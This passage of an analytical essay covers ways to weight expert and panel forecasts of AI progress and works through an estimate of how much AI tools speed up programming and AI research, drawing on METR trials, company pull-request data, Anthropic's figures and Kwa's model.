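and zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. Information is higher when the ranges are narrow. Calibration is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one did.

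Suppose two experts each give a median and a 90% range for ten questions about AI. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, four between its lower end and the median, five between the median and its upper end, and none above it. Cooke's formula gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second expert expects slower progress, and the counts, in the same order, are zero, three, three and four. Four true values in ten outside the range is far too many for a 90% range, and the score is 0.008. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets about 98% of the weight, and with a cutoff of 0.05 the first gets all of it.

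This is harsh, and may be too harsh for AI, because the formula treats the ten questions as independent when answers to questions about AI tend to move together. An expert who wrongly expected progress to slow down would be too low on most of them because of that single mistake. The test questions should also resemble the real one, since someone who predicts benchmark scores well may be poor at judging how much a developer's choice of tests inflates them.

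### Panels

Large expert panels usually discuss the evidence and agree on a text instead of scoring their members. The best-known example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The writing team decided what to change in response to comments. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the advisers, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a later one.

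Panel review is good at catching errors and at showing which findings people with different interests can accept, but AI develops faster than a panel can report on it. The panel used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April 2026, METR's 80% time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. The panel was not wrong, but within months its figure was a poor guide to what the most capable models could do.

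The report presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. Scenarios help governments plan, but someone who wants a single estimate also needs to know how likely each one is. The report also includes forecasts, which are easier to combine with other evidence and to score afterwards.

A panel's agreement with its sources is not independent confirmation either. Anson Ho, the first author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also helped write the report. In July 2026, a United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a second broad assessment, its *Preliminary Report*. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the first report, was one of two people who introduced the second. A conclusion that appears in both documents therefore counts as little more than one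 opinion.

### Who has been right

One way to weight experts is by how well they have predicted AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. By Todd's account, a reader would have done well to expect whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

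Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

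Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey about a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. So "almost everyone underestimated it" describes longer-range forecasts better than 12-month ones, although the 12-month forecasts also erred on the low side.

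How accurate company leaders' predictions look depends on how one scores them. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months, according to Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. A little over seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the claim only for Anthropic, a much easier target than all code. On a reasonable reading, the prediction had not come true even there. The writer expected it to take nine to 15 months from the date of the prediction.

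That is nearly right about the direction and rough speed of progress, but wrong about the deadline. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, grades by the deadline and counts Amodei's forecast as missed, along with one by Elon Musk and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, one had come true. Five famous predictions are too few to rank anybody, and people are more likely to remember a bold prediction that failed than a dull one that came true.

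A fairer method compares the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Redwood Research interprets Amodei's words as giving his prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. Someone who had given that outcome 80% would have done better by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 bits, where each bit is a factor of two. The Redwood Research writer claims to have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. A single forecast is therefore only weak evidence of who forecasts better, and it would take many separate forecasts to justify weights like those Cooke's method produces.

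### Why insiders' records are not enough

Todd's result is a good reason to stop dismissing company leaders' forecasts as marketing, but a weaker reason to adopt them. Progress was fast during the 18 months he examined, so anybody who always predicts fast progress would have looked good. Todd traces many of his early errors to one question, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so people who had assumed it would were right about many things at once. If progress slows, many of their forecasts may fail together, and we can't tell from their present record how soon they would notice.

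Company leaders also know things that others don't. Someone who has seen an unreleased model can forecast what released models will do in six months by describing what they have already seen. This advantage makes their short-term forecasts more valuable, but it doesn't extend to longer-term ones, so their record is less relevant there. They can also influence some outcomes, for example by telling their staff to use AI for most of their code. And they benefit when investors believe in rapid progress, so their forecasts would probably be optimistic whatever they had seen.

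Insiders' successful forecasts were about what models can do. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very quickly has clearly come true, but he sees little sign in growth, jobs or daily life that it has transformed the world, as was also predicted. Todd likewise notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now. A good record of predicting benchmark results should therefore add little weight to a company leader's opinion about the economy.

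An insider's forecast can be adjusted for bias in the same way as a test result. If a company leader says that something will happen in six months, Todd's rule suggests an estimate of about a year, with a range from six to 18 months. For a five-year forecast, the rule would give a range from five to 15 years, but nobody has tested it over such long periods, so the range should be wider.

### Estimate first, then allow for the cost of error

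Adjusting for bias aims to produce the most accurate estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Many people who use such estimates would rather err on one side, but they differ on which side, so a single estimate can't include everyone's caution. A government official may want to assume that AI is more capable than the evidence suggests, because being caught unprepared could be a disaster. A hospital manager may want to assume that it is less capable, because misplaced trust would harm patients.

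It is better to make the estimate first and bring in the cost of error when deciding what to do. Suppose that safeguards cost £1 million, and that a country without them would lose £50 million if AI exceeded 157 in the invented example. The safeguards are worth buying if

probability × £50 million > £1 million,

which means at any probability above 2%. At 7%, the government should buy them. Now suppose that a company could redesign its customer service around AI for £1 million, and would gain £5 million if AI exceeded 157 and nothing otherwise. It needs a probability above 20%, so at 7% it should wait. Both can use the same estimate and be as cautious as their own situation requires.

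Safety margins added to an estimate also tend to accumulate. If an evaluator, an adviser and a ministry each add two points in turn, the estimate rises from 154.3 to 160.3. The apparent chance of exceeding 157 rises from 7% to 96%, and the company goes ahead with a redesign that will probably fail. This can happen without anyone lying, and the margins can't be removed later unless everyone recorded what they added.

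The *International AI Safety Report* divides the work in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues assess the evidence but make no specific policy recommendations, leaving the decisions to governments. The separation isn't perfect, because their choice to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier already reflects a view about what matters.

There is a serious case for building caution into the estimate. Busy decision-makers often remember the central figure and forget the range, so a cautious figure may lead to better decisions than an accurate one. Published ranges are too narrow because they leave out errors nobody thought of, and failing a test doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The UN panel warns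 that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act.

A rule that assumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise is also harder to manipulate. If safeguards depend on an estimated probability instead, a company that dislikes them has a reason to argue for a lower estimate, and it usually has more data than the regulator. Several companies did something similar to assuming danger in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

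But those companies could admit that they didn't know whether their models could help novices and still be cautious in their decision, adding the safeguards because the possible harm was so large. The worry about narrow ranges is a good reason to widen them, and the worry about missed abilities is a good reason to shift the estimate further upward. Both changes belong in the estimate because they make it more accurate.

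An evaluator can help with the two remaining problems, the busy reader and the reluctant company, by publishing a second number. In the invented example, the estimate is 154.3, and the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding 157.4. A regulator could use the second figure as the planning value in a rule, and fix the 5% in advance so that companies can't bargain over it case by case. A hospital could plan with a lower figure, 151.2, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below.

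## A worked estimate of how much AI speeds up software work and AI research

Academics, nonprofits and AI companies have all published figures on how much AI speeds up programmers. In one trial, programmers were 19% slower with AI. A software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI reached its target in the tenth month. Anthropic reports that its engineers now contribute more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities at different dates.

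### Three quantities

Time per task is how long a coding task takes with AI, compared with how long the same person would need without it. Output per programmer is how much useful work a programmer finishes in a month. The pace of AI research is how fast a company's models improve, compared with how fast they would improve if its staff had no AI.

A large speedup in coding can mean only a small speedup in software work or AI research, because coding is only part of a programmer's job and AI research also needs computing power. METR (2026) discusses an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for the tasks people give it by 80%, a fivefold speedup. If those tasks account for 11% of all work, the gain in output under a standard economic formula is 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%.

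The result also depends on which tasks one counts. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends 39 hours on her usual work, at her usual speed, and one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. She has done 59 hours' worth of work in 40, so she seems to be 1.48 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as useful as two hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by 2.5%. AI saved her no time on the tasks she would have done anyway. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call tasks like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks". They show in *Formal Uplift* that the gain in value generally falls between the speedup on the tasks people would do without AI and the speedup on the tasks they do once they have it.

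### Developers who would not work without AI

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on major open-source projects. It randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), though the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The forecast speedup had been 24% to 40%, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

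The slowdown result is now out of date, because the tools were from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people's estimates of their own speed differed from the measurements by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust such estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x.

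METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some did not take part. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A participant in the first trial also wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, about not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

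An invented case shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a developer's submitted tasks take 4% less time with AI, and he holds back a fifth of his work, which AI would cut to a quarter of the time. All his work together then takes

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.82

of the time it would take without AI. He is 1.22 times as fast, but the trial reports 1.04. Nobody timed the missing tasks, so the true bias could be larger or smaller.

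Studies of what people choose to do with AI have the opposite bias. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this as a soft upper bound. Epoch AI gives the reason in its own study of engineers who use OpenAI's Codex: without AI, they would have built less or something different.

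METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even these value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

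### Doubling pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the main codebase. The records cover 802 developers. Those active for at least three months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

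Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The same approach gives an average gain of 22% over all the months of use, while two alternative methods give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. argue that the alternatives understate an effect that grows with use, because they count the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a calendar effect rather than an effect of AI. Their argument is plausible, but the data can't show whether they are right.

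The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company did not have to undo a larger share of pull requests either. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Faults that take months to appear would not show up in these data. The company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on its use, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on the industry average. In codebases started before 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant.

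Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software production in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

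| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same people can therefore truthfully report a 180% rise in coding activity, measured in commits, and a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They also found that new apps became more common overall across four app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

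The number of releases may understate the gain, because each release can contain more than before and the marketplaces do not cover software that companies build for themselves. The number of lines of code almost certainly overstates it.

### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are more recent and much larger. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, a filing for the company's sale of shares puts Claude's portion above 90% in September and the code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

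The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, but the main estimate of the gain was only 1.46 times. Companies also calculate the share differently. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron lists shares from Google (75%), Airbnb (60%) and others, and warns that some refer to new code and others to shipped code or AI-assisted work. Anthropic's 80% counted only merged code, while its leaders' earlier estimates of 90% included scripts and experiments.

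Anthropic calls the eightfold figure for the amount of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. The jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter is harder to explain. The filing does not define a "contribution" and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. A different way of counting could explain part of the jump, and heavier use of agents could explain more, since Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Neither explanation implies that engineers became five or six times as productive that quarter.

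According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The estimate measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and that this work now takes staff no time while everything else takes as long as before. Staff would then need 74% of the time and be 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain from the work Claude leads is smaller, because people still supervise it. They also save time on work where Claude only collaborates, but the estimate doesn't show how much.

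### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to infer researchers' output from Anthropic's code. Kwa argues that eight times as much code implies that AI has more than doubled what each researcher gets done. His simplest model is

U = M^β,

where M is the multiple of code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the multiple of their total output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

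It also fixes how easily more code can make up for less of other work, such as thinking and writing. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and it is 1 in the simplest model. Kwa tried other values:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
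| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code can't replace other work, researchers soon have enough code and turn to other things. They would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup would produce the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4. At M = 45, Kwa's approximation is about 40 times as sensitive to the elasticity, so this argument doesn't apply to the figure in the filing.

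The other assumptions matter more. In the simplest model, U falls below 2 if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, or if the new code is worth less than four times the old amount. Kwa found some evidence on the second possibility in METR's first trial, where ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks with AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI lengthens code by the same ratio at Anthropic and the extra lines add nothing, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4. A version of his model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code then gives a U of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the eightfold figure more than about twofold, because most of the increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate of U is about 2.5.

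Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold gain is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give a 1.6-fold gain.

The GitHub data support Rush. Lines of code there rose about six times as much as commits, so line counts can probably mislead by far more than a factor of 1.83. A reader commenting on Kwa's post also questions whether more code means more discoveries. The reader's team can test more product ideas than before, but finds good ones about as often.

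Even a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output would not double the pace of research, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.83-fold increase in output makes research 1.77 times as fast, while Rush's version makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

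### The estimate

The table shows how much weight each source gets as evidence about late 2026. Results are multiples of what people would do without AI unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Quantity measured | Date | Result | Likely direction of error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Time per task | February to June 2025 | 0.84 times as fast | Much too low, because the tools are old | None |
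| METR's second trial | Time per task | From August 2025 | 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast | Too low | High, as a lower bound |
| METR's transcripts | Time per task, only for work done with AI | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times as fast | Too high | Low |
| METR's survey | Value of respondents' own work | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Too high for its date | Low |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per programmer | Up to April 2026 | 1.46 times | Too high for a typical company, too low for newer tools | High |
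| Demirer and colleagues | Releases per programmer | 2022 to 2026 | 1.3 times | Probably too low | Medium |
| Anthropic and its filing | Code per engineer | April to September 2026 | 8 and 45 times the 2024 level | Far too high as a measure of output | Very low |
| Anthropic's automation index | Share of research that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% | Unclear, since it does not measure speed | Very low |
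| Kwa | Output per researcher at Anthropic | April to June 2026 | About 2.5 times | Probably too high | Low |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Pace of model improvement | October 2026 | About twice the earlier pace | Could be either | High |

The ranges below are the author's judgement, and each should have roughly an 80% chance of containing the true value. They come from adjusting for bias, as in the earlier example about office work, but with rougher numbers.

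**Current AI tools let experienced programmers finish coding tasks an estimated 1.3 to 3 times as fast, with a central estimate of 1.8.** This covers only coding they would have done anyway. The second trial's results average about 1.1, and allowing for the missing tasks raises that to perhaps 1.25 for late 2025. METR's survey respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. If they exaggerated both figures by the same proportion, that ratio is unaffected. Another year of improvement at that rate would raise 1.25 to 1.9. The central estimate is slightly lower in case they also exaggerated the improvement.

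At companies that have adopted the tools widely, **output per programmer** is an estimated 1.2 to 2 times what it would be without AI, with a central estimate of 1.5. This starts from the 1.46 reported by He et al. Better tools and more experience since April should have raised that figure, but most companies are less suited to AI than the one studied, and a pull request may now be worth less. The 30% rise in releases is a reason to keep the lower end close to 1.

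**AI made research at Anthropic an estimated 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast in October 2026, with a central estimate of 1.7.** On METR's figures, the company was improving its models at about twice its old pace and would have managed 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7. Kwa's and Rush's figures convert to between 1.3 and 1.8 for the spring, which is compatible with this estimate. The central estimate is higher than the one for ordinary programmers because Anthropic's staff use AI more heavily and have access to unreleased models. There is too little evidence to say whether other AI companies are faster or slower.

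### Which contradictions remain

METR's 19% slowdown and the doubling of pull requests can both be true. The measurements are up to a year apart, and METR measured time per task rather than monthly output. Experience with AI may also matter, since output in He and colleagues' study rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

Kwa's estimate need not conflict with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had brought it "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace. Kwa's 2.83 is for researchers' output, and the equivalent for the overall pace, 1.77, is below two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration. He could have been right then, and METR right about October, because the two estimates are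 for different dates.

AI progress can accelerate even when AI is not speeding up research. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found in capability measures to reasoning models, a new kind of product. People could have invented them without help from AI.

Other estimates do conflict. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, while Kwa considers anything below 0.5 implausible at Anthropic because it would require too extreme a coding speedup. The two estimates describe different stages of work, so both could be right. It is also possible that the elasticity at Anthropic is low and that the eightfold figure includes a lot of code that is of little use.

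Public discoveries are only partly consistent with a much faster pace of research. METR (2026) reported in August that people were finding security flaws in software at a sharply higher rate and mathematical results at a somewhat higher one, but it saw no dramatic acceleration in optimisations. Of the three, optimisation is probably the most similar to AI research. The companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, as METR acknowledges, and outsiders can't tell how many.

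Programmers still report much larger speedups than trials measure. Survey respondents said they worked three times as fast with AI, only months after a trial had measured speedups of 1.04 and 1.22 times. Tasks missing from the trial and new kinds of work explain some of the difference, but nobody knows how much of it is exaggeration.

### What would move the ranges

A trial that programmers are willing to join would do most to narrow the range for time per task. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. If one of these found a gain below 1.3 with current tools, almost all the remaining evidence for large savings would be self-reports. A newer METR pilot gives everyone AI, so programmers who refuse to work without it can still take part. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude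 Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. This design can measure how much better one model is than another, but not the gain over working without AI.

The most useful missing data on output per programmer are records of when each bug appeared. He and colleagues found that pull requests that fix bugs rose faster than pull requests overall at the company they studied, but without these records they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. If most of the bugs were new, the true gain would be nearer 1.2 than 1.5.

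Anthropic already holds much of the evidence for research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how they divide computing power, and suggest sharing sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. Records of researchers' time would replace Kwa's guess that they used to spend half of it coding. Engineers could also compare samples of code from 2024 and 2026 to judge how much a line now accomplishes. If the real increase in the spring was eightfold, Kwa's method gives a pace of research about 1.8 times what it would have been without AI. If the increase was 2.5-fold, the pace was about 1.3 times as fast. The same figures from OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic is typical.
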